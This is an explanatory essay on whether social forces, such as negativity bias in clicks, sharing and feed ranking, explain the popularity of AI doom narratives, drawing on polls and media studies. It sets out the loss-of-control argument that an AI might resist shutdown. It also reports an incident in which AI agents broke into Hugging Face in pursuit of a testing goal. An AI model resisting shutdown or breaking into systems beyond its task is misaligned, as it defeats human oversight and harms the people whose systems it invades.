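# Do social forces explain the popularity of AI doom narratives?

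## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

An AI doom narrative is a public account in which advanced artificial intelligence may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Such accounts are older than today's chatbots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set one out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking regularly discussed the danger. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google to speak freely about it. Interest then faded, and in March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* Less than six months later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days.

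Some writers attribute the popularity of AI doom narratives to social forces. They argue that bad news sells, frightening stories spread easily, and people have always liked stories about the end of the world, so the warnings would have found an audience whether or not anyone had good grounds for them. That may be right, but people use the claim to mean several things, some much harder to establish than others, and "popularity" also has more than one meaning.

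### The narrative and the argument behind it

The definition leaves out warnings about jobs, bias and energy use, but in practice writers mix these with warnings about extinction. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, James A. Lewis tries to explain talk of extinction, yet his best example of exaggerated fear leading to bad policy is the fear of unemployment. The public may mix them too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers well before they heard about extinction, so part of the audience for a doom narrative may already have been angry about something else.

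"Doom" also covers more than one route to disaster. A group using AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone would fit the definition, but a cyberattack on a hospital would not, even if every patient died. Most of the argument is about loss of control. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intended. A system with other goals could treat people as an obstacle and resist being switched off, since shutdown would stop it from reaching those goals. If it were more capable than its overseers, it might well succeed. None of this requires malice or consciousness, as Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explains.

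Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and joined its board in September 2026. He expects that if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it." Critics dispute the premises. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports one MIT Technology Review contributor's view that there is no realistic pathway from present-day AI to the death of everyone.

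### Seen, repeated, believed

Popularity here means how widely a narrative is seen, repeated or believed, and these three can differ. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", his post got roughly 1 million views and about 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about one repost for every 200 views, and reposting doesn't always mean believing, since some people repost things to mock them.

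Belief is harder to define, because the narrative includes the word "may". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10%. He would have to tell a pollster that AI could kill everyone, but if his figure is just above 10%, he would also have to say that it probably won't. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm.

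An experiment on headlines can show that fear gets clicks, which is evidence about what people see. It doesn't show whether anyone who clicked told a friend or changed their mind.

### Selection and tracking

Neighbours in a street's chat group might post one morning about a lost cat, a blocked drain, a misdelivered parcel and a stranger trying car doors. By evening they are discussing only the stranger. Nobody lied or set the agenda; the other messages just got no replies. This is selection, the process by which some messages are noticed, repeated and rewarded while others disappear. Here the neighbours' taste for alarm drives it. That taste is a non-rational force, meaning a cause that makes a claim spread, or makes people believe it, regardless of the evidence for it.

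When a resident finds the chat full of warnings, whether they should go out and check the car depends on whether the popularity of a warning tracks its truth. It does if the warning would have been less popular had the danger been smaller.

To use made-up numbers, suppose thieves work the street one week in ten. In weeks when they do, the warning fills the chat nine times out of ten. In weeks when they don't, a nervous neighbour sets off the same uproar three times out of ten. The likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false, is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. A resident who sees the uproar should raise the probability of thieves from 10% to 25%. The chat is still worth reading even though three in four of these alarms are false.

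If the neighbours were jumpier, so that a week without thieves produced an uproar eight times out of ten, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.1. The same uproar would then raise the resident's estimate that thieves came from 10% to roughly 11%. An uproar in the chat would be as likely as before when thieves come, but it would be nearly useless as a warning.

Residents had a taste for alarm in both versions, so showing that it exists doesn't settle whether the alarm in the chat tracks the presence of thieves. To settle that, we would have to know how much alarm there is in the chat during a week without thieves. A resident who saw the stranger through the window also has evidence that didn't come from the chat.

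### Three strengths of the claim

The mildest version of the claim is that social forces amplify the narrative, so that more people see, repeat or believe it than otherwise would. A law professor writing in Undark takes roughly this position on a public statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks most of the signatories are genuinely worried, and also that social and market forces helped to produce the statement. These views are compatible, and even someone certain that AI will kill everyone could hold both. The claim could still be false, because it requires that some social forces promote the narrative and that they outweigh whatever holds it back. People who make the claim often check only one of these conditions.

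A much stronger claim is that social forces amplify the narrative so much that its popularity is no evidence of whether it is true. This requires a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning the narrative would be about as popular if AI posed little danger as it would be if the danger were great. Lichtenberg comes close to this claim when he discusses the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a self-reinforcing process in which a belief spreads because it seems more plausible the more often people hear it. He points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make Coxon more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

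If the popularity of a doom narrative carries no information about whether it is true, neither believers nor sceptics can use it as evidence. A person who gave extinction a 10% chance before the post went viral should still give it 10% afterwards. However, the spread of belief among people who test AI systems for a living might carry some information even if a hundred million views carry none.

The strongest claim is that social forces explain the belief so fully that those who hold it should give it up. Philosophers call this a debunking explanation, an account of why people hold a belief that, if correct, removes their reason to trust it. They dispute whether a belief's origins can ever discredit it in this way. If they can, the explanation has to show why people believe doom narratives, not just why they view or repost them. It has to fit the particular people who are told to give the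 belief up, including any who worked through the loss-of-control argument for themselves, like the resident at the window. It also can't start by assuming the belief is false, because then that assumption, rather than the social forces, would be the reason to reject it. Even an explanation that met all these conditions would only remove a reason to think AI is dangerous, without giving a reason to think it is safe.

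It is tempting to prove amplification, which is fairly easy, and then to talk as if one had debunked the belief.

### Four views of why the warnings spread

Lewis gives the classic statement of the view that people have a penchant for horror stories. He argues that competition for attention rewards these stories because scary ones draw larger audiences than happy ones, and that companies and commentators who noticed this have set off "a self-reinforcing cycle of warnings". He declares the warnings "nonsense with no basis in fact" at the outset, citing a list of earlier alarms that came to nothing, and only then asks why people make them. He does not infer that the warnings are false from people's reasons for making them. A reader who does not already agree that they are false gets only an argument that social forces amplify them.

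Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, gives a more personal version in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He has watched people start with mild statements about danger, receive attention and praise, grow more alarmist, and then feel bound to stay consistent with what they had said. Ng too regards the extinction scenarios as closer to science fiction than to science. Yet he grants that an individual's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight, so he comes close to refusing to debunk the scenarios by explaining why people promote them.

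One can believe that social forces explain the popularity of AI doom narratives without assuming that the alarm is false. A New York Times essay relayed by Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* places Coxon in a line of public panics that includes climate change and Covid, and allows that some of them will prove more far-sighted than others. The AI story may also lack features that help such stories spread. Climate change is a story "we know how to tell, and sell", according to a piece in The Spectator Australia, with villains, penance and small tasks for everyone, while superintelligence offers none of these.

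In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball describes the doom story as "imposed by the AI industry itself", a more specific source than human nature. He says the industry drew on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of genius inventors whose creations no one else can understand. Ball suspects that the inventors have come to believe this myth, so the sincerity of Coxon and Hubinger does not refute him. He objects to the framing and to who gets treated as an expert, and says the real counter-argument is not about the probabilities. Others on this side, including Serazio in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), put more weight on commercial motive.

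A third group says attention rose because AI systems changed. They argue that warnings grew louder as AI began to do what Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls "legitimately scary things". Their main example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in pursuit of a testing goal. Some experts also became more worried. Christiano had long expected gradual progress that people could make safe, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

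This claim says that the popularity of doom narratives tracks the danger, but its supporters usually leave out a step. Popularity that rises after break-ins by AI agents tracks the danger of extinction only if the break-ins are evidence about that danger, and Big Technology, for one, calls the extinction percentages guesswork. Coxon's post in September reached a much larger audience than Sharma's in February, but that doesn't settle whether popularity tracks danger, because both the AI systems and the public mood changed in those months. Lichtenberg cites polling that dates the public's turn against data centers to February and March.

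The last view holds that social forces make people play down their fears about AI, the reverse of the usual claim. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains that people who fear extinction understate that fear around others. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material, and the official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out. Soares also reports that members of Congress praised his book in private but none would endorse it in public. The campaign group PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. Coxon makes the same complaint about his former employers, saying that many leaders choose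 their words carefully for the press and voice their fears in private, according to 444's *Túl a félúton az AI teljes hatalomátvétele felé* (2026).

These witnesses are not neutral. Soares was promoting the book, and a communications firm reportedly helped arrange Coxon's interviews, although Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the investigation behind that report did not challenge what he said about the risk. If the witnesses are still right, embarrassment and career worries kept the people closest to the technology from expressing the full extent of their concern for years, and some of the public alarm in September 2026 came from people who had stopped holding back.

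## How popular AI doom narratives are

Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views, but it was one post in one month. Whether AI doom narratives are popular in general depends on how much AI news concerns extinction, how many people believe it might happen, and how many bring it up without being asked. Researchers have measured all three, at least roughly, and the results differ widely.

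### A small share of the news

The most direct count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which analyzed 42,853 English-language articles about AI published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles (38%) that reported a harm or risk and to sort those harms into categories. Existential risks, which included loss of control as well as extinction, appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported harms, or about 2.8% of all the articles. Half of the articles that reported harms covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal risks such as privacy and discrimination.

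The researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and judged that GPT-4o had put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. They kept only the categories, including existential risk, in which it caught at least 70% of cases. Even if it missed 30% of existential articles and wrongly flagged none, the true share would be only about 4% of AI coverage. A bigger problem is that they could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles on their list, partly because of paywalls. They also counted articles, not readers, so a front-page story about extinction has the same weight as a short item that hardly anyone read.

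Broader categories give much bigger numbers. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers sorted 12,385 articles about AI harms from six countries under a different scheme, and 20% of the American ones fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes weak chatbot guardrails as well as human extinction. Left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about guardrails, and right-leaning ones mostly about mass harm and extinction, so the 20% figure far overstates the share of doom coverage.

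Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, went further back, to 2018. They grouped the vocabulary of 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets into topics. Existential risk was one of dozens of topics, which also included cancer, surveillance and robot vacuum cleaners.

All of these collections end in 2024, before two of the best-known doom narratives appeared. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) treats the scenario "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as the main existential-risk texts of 2025. Reliable readership figures for either are hard to find. Sales and page visits would be only a rough guide, since many people don't finish the books they buy and others learn the argument from interviews.

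### What people say when pollsters ask

In 2026, between 17% and 73% of Americans endorsed some version of the doom narrative, depending on the question. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, in which 73% said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But people can be concerned about extinction without thinking it is likely, and even a one in a hundred chance would probably justify concern.

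The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% believed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* cited the combined figure of 63%. Only 48% wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but didn't say they wanted a pause.

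Asking whether extinction is "likely" also lowers the number. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Someone with odds like Hubinger's could count as concerned in Quinnipiac's poll and still fall outside Jain's 27%. Jain's poll was also taken before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's post, while the other two were taken after, so some of the gap may be a real change of opinion. Because the questions differed too, there is no way to separate that change from the effect of the wording.

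Far fewer people treat the danger as a priority. Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't list AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and listed AI. Jain's title attributes this to not caring. Some of the 25% may think nothing can be done, and others may never have considered the risk until a pollster asked about it.

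Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) is a better guide to what people bring up themselves. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, and 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked this 57% for their main reason, in their own words. According to the chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, the most common answer, from 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Another 18% named its effect on accurate information, and 17% named people's ability to control AI.

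Control is the category closest to the doom narrative, and 17% of 57% is about 10% of all adults. Not all of them had extinction in mind. The man Pew quotes as an example was worried that society would regulate AI too slowly. But Pew asked only for the main reason, so the 10% also leaves out anyone who feared extinction but was more concerned about something else, such as pupils' thinking skills.

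Extinction also ranks low when pollsters list it alongside other worries. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, without naming AI, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about misinformation and 83% about personal privacy. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll that Americans had significant concerns about future AI threatening humans but were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

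*P(doom) versus AI optimism* has a much more reassuring headline than these polls, but its results are consistent with them. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Guingrich and Graziano studied how common extreme views of AI are. They recruited 402 Americans online, had half of them talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes, and then asked everyone about AI. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier and more neurotic participants had less favourable views of AI.

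*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study with fieldwork from June 2023, so despite the headline, it doesn't show what Americans thought in 2026. The study doesn't contradict other polling from that time. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". A large minority, 46%, said they were very or somewhat concerned, but the majority did not.

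It is unclear whether knowing more about AI makes people more or less afraid of it. Guingrich and Graziano found that people more at ease with technology were more favourable to AI. But MarketingProfs reports that when YouGov repeated its question in late 2024, 36% of all adults were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. These results could both be right, because being at ease with technology is different from claiming to know about AI.

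### What a few headlines change

View counts would be a fair stand-in for belief in doom narratives if seeing one made people believe it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it does in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They also tested the common criticism that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as bias and misinformation.

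Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. Each participant outside the control group saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

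Reading the five extinction headlines in a row raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. They measured these effects immediately after participants read the headlines, and the effects may well have faded within days.

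The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction headlines distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first, the headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms. In the second, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. This was the only result that supported the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found a small difference in the opposite direction.

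People also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but as having about the same impact if they happened. The similar impact ratings are strange, since existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps participants gave every serious harm a high score, which left no room at the top of the scale for extinction. Or they may not have been imagining extinction, in which case polls that ask how worried people are about it may not mean much either.

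The experiments deal with what individuals worry about, but the complaint about distraction is partly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the findings don't settle the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. Even if an article about extinction leaves readers as worried about bias as before, a ministry with only one AI team could still move that team from working on bias to working on extinction.

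### From 2014 to late 2026

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* warns that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare. Two series help here. YouGov asks about the end of the human race, and Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew's question does not cover extinction.

| Period | What people could see | What pollsters measured |
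|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | |
| 2021–2022 | ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | 37%, then 38%, more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) |
| 2023 | The extinction statement in May, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November | 46% concerned about the end of the human race (YouGov); 52% more concerned than excited |
| 2024 | Extinction in a small share of AI news | 36% concerned about the end of the human race (MarketingProfs); 51% more concerned than excited |
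| 2025 | "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Concern about the end of the human race rises again after March (YouGov); 50% more concerned than excited |
| January–June 2026 | Sharma's resignation | 27% think extinction likely (Jain); 52% more concerned than excited |
| July–September 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation | 63% see at least a moderate risk (The Blaze); 73% concerned about human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) |

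There is little evidence from the early years. Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI well before ChatGPT. In 2023 the subject reached governments. *Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and a Nature editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday.

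The hardest part of the timeline to explain is the ten-point fall in concern about the end of the human race between April 2023 and December 2024. The fall is larger than chance would produce in samples of this size, although the 2023 question came at the end of a short series about AI, which may have influenced the answers. People presumably liked frightening stories as much in 2024 as in 2023, so that taste can't explain the fall unless something else changed, such as the novelty of ChatGPT wearing off. The view that popularity tracks danger can't explain the fall on its own either, because AI systems became more capable over the same period.

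Gallup (2026) gives the dip some indirect support. The share of Americans who trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly rose for two years, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Trust therefore grew over roughly the period when fear of extinction fell, and declined after that fear had begun to rise again, although a question about businesses is very different from one about extinction.

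*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that Pew's broader measure of concern, by contrast, jumped 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since. But among adults under 30, concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Over the same two years, the share of that age group who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Job losses look like a more obvious source of their worry than extinction.

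People's beliefs about AI doom differ from the coverage they see in other ways too. In 2024 more than a third of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, when only about one in 35 articles about AI mentioned that kind of risk. They may have got the idea from films, friends or the poll itself. The people with the most exposure also don't seem to be the most worried. In the 27-country collection, 9.1% of harm articles in right-leaning outlets covered existential risk, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning ones. Yet 46% of Democrats told YouGov they feared a technology would end humanity, compared with 37% of Republicans, and in the Politico poll the two sides were equally likely to call destruction almost certain.

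Repetition is the measure with the least evidence. Content analyses measure what outlets publish and polls measure what people tell pollsters, but neither covers what people pass on to each other. Most figures for that come from individual posts like Sharma's, and people only looked up those figures because the posts had already gone viral.

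## Whether clicks, shares and rankings reward bad news

Few studies track how AI doom narratives spread from reader to reader, but researchers have measured how bad news in general performs at almost every step between a newsroom and its audience. An editor picks a story and writes a headline, or sometimes writes several and tests them against one another. Some people who see the chosen headline click on it, and some of those post a link. A platform such as Facebook or X then ranks that link against other posts in other people's feeds. Alarm could help a story at one step and hurt it at the next.

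Editors choose stories before readers can click on or share them. According to a research summary in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, they give events more prominence when they are very negative, very large and unexpected. Human extinction would meet all three criteria, but newsrooms mostly report events that have already happened, so a warning about it gets into the news when somebody resigns, signs a statement or publishes a book.

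### What Upworthy's readers clicked on

The best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 that at its peak reached more people than the New York Times. Its editors usually had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They picked the most promising ones and showed each to a random group of visitors. Every group was offered the same story, so any reliable difference in clicks came from the presentation.

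*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials from January 2013 to April 2015. The trials covered about 105,000 headline versions, which drew some 5.7 million clicks. The journal accepted the team's analysis plan before they got access to the data behind the main results, so they couldn't pick whichever pattern came out strongest. They dropped trials in which the headline never varied, along with some others, and kept 12,448.

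They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to a low click rate. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would mean about 142 clicks per 10,000 viewers instead of 139. Headline length had a larger effect. Lengthening a headline by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between headlines) raised the odds of a click by about 4%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of negative words raised them by 1.5%.

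The result has held up despite a possible flaw in the data. In 2024 the archive's publishers announced that 22% of its trials might not have assigned visitors at random. Matias (2024), one of the publishers, says their best guess is that a fault in the system that stored copies of Upworthy's pages showed the same headline to everyone who arrived during a given period. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect trials and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, by a second team, had also found that negative emotion words raised clicks, and that result held up too.

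The trials compared different headlines for the same story, and the most common negative words in those headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". The 2.3% is therefore an estimate of what an editor gains by making a story's headline more negative. The trials can't show whether an article on human extinction would get more readers than an article on an AI system that finds new antibiotics.

Readers may also tire of the style. Upworthy's later stories got far fewer clicks than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its clickbait worked best while it was new. Other explanations are possible, such as a change in the site's audience.

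### Fear lowered clicks

Robertson and colleagues found that words associated with sadness raised clicks on headlines and words associated with joy lowered them, as they had predicted. A headline with one standard deviation more sadness words had 0.7% higher odds of a click. They had also expected words associated with fear and anger to raise clicks, and people who say that bad news sells often mean that fear sells. But one standard deviation more fear words lowered the odds by 0.7%, and anger words had no clear effect.

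The fear result is small, and it relies on a word list as a proxy for fear. The headlines covered subjects such as parenting, women's rights and entertainment, and none of the seven topics the team sorted them into was AI. Perhaps a claim that machines may kill everyone affects readers in a way that "scary" in a headline about schools does not. Even so, the Upworthy trials are hard to cite as proof that doom narratives attract clicks, because such narratives are above all frightening, and fear was not the kind of negativity that attracted clicks in these trials.

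The gains were much larger when a headline was negative about a group of people. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) examined 43,932 headlines from the Upworthy archive. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, language about group identity alone raised it by 5.9%, and the two together raised it by 9.9%. Negativity about a group the reader doesn't belong to raised it by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group. The study shares its data and some of its authors with the earlier paper, so it isn't an independent confirmation, but it suggests that part of the appeal of bad news is having someone to blame.

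The plainest version of the doom narrative has no out-group, because everybody dies and nobody in particular is at fault. Other versions do have one. Coxon's post, for example, accused Anthropic and OpenAI by name. If today's readers resemble Upworthy's, that accusation should attract more clicks than an abstract warning about superintelligence. Articles that ridicule AI doomers would also benefit, because they too are negative about an out-group.

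The Upworthy evidence mostly concerns one website's audience in one country, but a very different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, studied people in 17 countries on six continents. About 1,100 participants watched seven BBC World News stories in random order while finger sensors recorded their skin conductance and pulse, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. On average, participants had stronger physical reactions to the negative stories.

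However, the participants didn't choose what to watch, and physical reactions are a poor guide to what someone would choose. In some countries the difference was not statistically significant, and individuals varied so much that Soroka and colleagues see room for more positive news. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, studied the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews over six months and again found lasting differences between people in their taste for negative news.

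### What people pass on

Studies of sharing give much less consistent results than the Upworthy trials, which measured clicks. Clicking is private, but sharing tells other people something about the person who shares, so someone may read a grim article to the end and still not want to send it to anyone they know.

The strongest evidence that sharing rewards bad news comes from *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024). The researchers counted the Facebook and Twitter (now X) posts that linked to 95,282 articles published from 2019 to 2021 by the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post. Negative articles got 1.91 times as many shares as comparable articles that weren't negative, with 98% more on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter.

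This effect is much bigger than 2.3%, partly because it compares whole articles and not single words. But Watson and colleagues did not assign articles to readers at random, and much of the bad news in 2020 was about a pandemic. People may have shared an article about a hospital running out of beds for the rational reason that it was important. The result held when the researchers controlled for topic, but a topic such as local news could include both an article about a full hospital and one about its new car park.

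In *News source bias and sentiment on social media*, Knutson, Hsu and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 30 million posts that 182 American news sources put on Twitter between 2011 and 2020. They separated agitating negative posts from dull ones. To compare outlets of different sizes, they ranked each post by reposts against the others from the same outlet in the same year. Agitating negative posts ranked 3.27 percentiles higher than posts without such content. Dull negative posts ranked 0.7 percentiles higher, and positive posts ranked between one and two percentiles lower.

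More partisan outlets published more arousing negative posts and got more reposts for them. This pattern was clearest in posts about politics and did not appear in posts about science and technology, so AI doom may spread this way mainly when it becomes a political story. Over the decade, the advantage of arousing negative posts also grew among less partisan outlets. Knutson blames these outlets for copying partisan ones to get more engagement, according to Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024).

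The best-known study on the subject, Berger and Milkman's *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2011), found that positive articles were more likely than negative ones to make the New York Times list of most emailed articles. The researchers recorded all 6,956 articles that appeared on the newspaper's home page over three months in late 2008, and one in five made the list. The difference remained after they allowed for how prominently the newspaper had displayed each article and for how surprising, interesting or useful it was.

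Berger and Milkman argue that arousal moves people to share. Articles that evoked anger, anxiety or awe were shared more, while sad articles were shared less. One of the most anxiety-inducing articles reported the worst day for stocks in two decades, and one of the most awe-inspiring reported a treatment that seemed to have cured a patient of AIDS. In follow-up experiments, they varied the emotion directly and found that it affected people's willingness to share.

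Berger and Milkman's findings suggest that an AI doom narrative's anxiety encourages sharing, while its general gloom discourages it. Awe, which they describe as admiration in the face of something greater than oneself, may also help, and some accounts of superintelligence seem designed to produce it. But hopeful stories about AI can produce awe without the gloom, so the findings might well imply that they are shared more than doom narratives.

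Readers of the New York Times preferred to share good news in 2008 and bad news from 2019 to 2021. The difference may be due to the audience. In 2008, 82% of sharing was with friends and relatives, whom people presumably don't want to depress, whereas posts on Twitter are often aimed at strangers and opponents. The mood of the country and the business of news had also changed. The later studies also have mixed results. Pivecka, Ratzinger and Florack (2022), in *Emotions and virality*, had people code over 3,000 tweets by five Austrian party leaders and found that negative tweets were less likely to be retweeted and emotionally arousing ones more likely. Watson and colleagues cite a study of Dutch news articles in which positivity predicted sharing better than negativity did.

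Some emotions also have opposite effects on clicking and sharing. Sadness raised clicks at Upworthy but lowered emailing at the New York Times, while fear lowered clicks at Upworthy and anxiety raised emailing at the Times. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people choose what to read and what to share for different reasons. If so, a frightening article about AI could get fewer clicks than a sad one but still spread more widely, because a larger proportion of its readers would send it on.

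### What the platform shows first

A platform that earns money from attention has a reason to show people whatever they will react to. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, repost or linger for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied what this ranking favoured in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February of that year, they had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user. They compared these with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed, and asked the users about every tweet.

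The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more anxiety and sadness, by 0.23 and 0.22. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average tweet the algorithm picked would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets and more anxious than about 59%. Users had chosen whom to follow, so a general preference for gloomy accounts can't explain the gap.

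The ranking only partly reflected what users said they wanted. When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users preferred the algorithm's selection only slightly to the chronological one overall, and they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets to the algorithm's. The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they valued most, and it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed.

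The ranking therefore seems to be a non-rational force in addition to the audience's taste. Its size is harder to estimate, because the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, the study captured a single moment, and X may have changed its algorithm since. Ranking of this kind presumably helped Coxon's post spread, but an audit from 2023 can't show how much. Platforms can also choose to counter alarming content. Robertson and colleagues mention that Facebook introduced new algorithmic policies in response to Upworthy's methods.

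### People who avoid the news

Every trial described so far studied people who were already looking at the news, but a growing number of people avoid it. In the Reuters Institute's latest Digital News Report, an average of 42% of respondents across 48 countries said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017, according to Richter (2026), in *Bad News Overload?*. The top reason in the previous year's edition was the news's effect on people's mood, at 39%, followed by the amount of news and the coverage of war, according to Singh (2026), in *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?*. Clear Europe reports that the share of people who say they are very or extremely interested in the news has fallen by 13 percentage points since 2021.

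This is consistent with the click data. The same person may click on the grimmest headline and then delete the app. Or people may differ in how they respond to bad news, as the variation in Soroka's experiment suggests, and those who can't bear it may be dropping out, which leaves an audience that tolerates it better.

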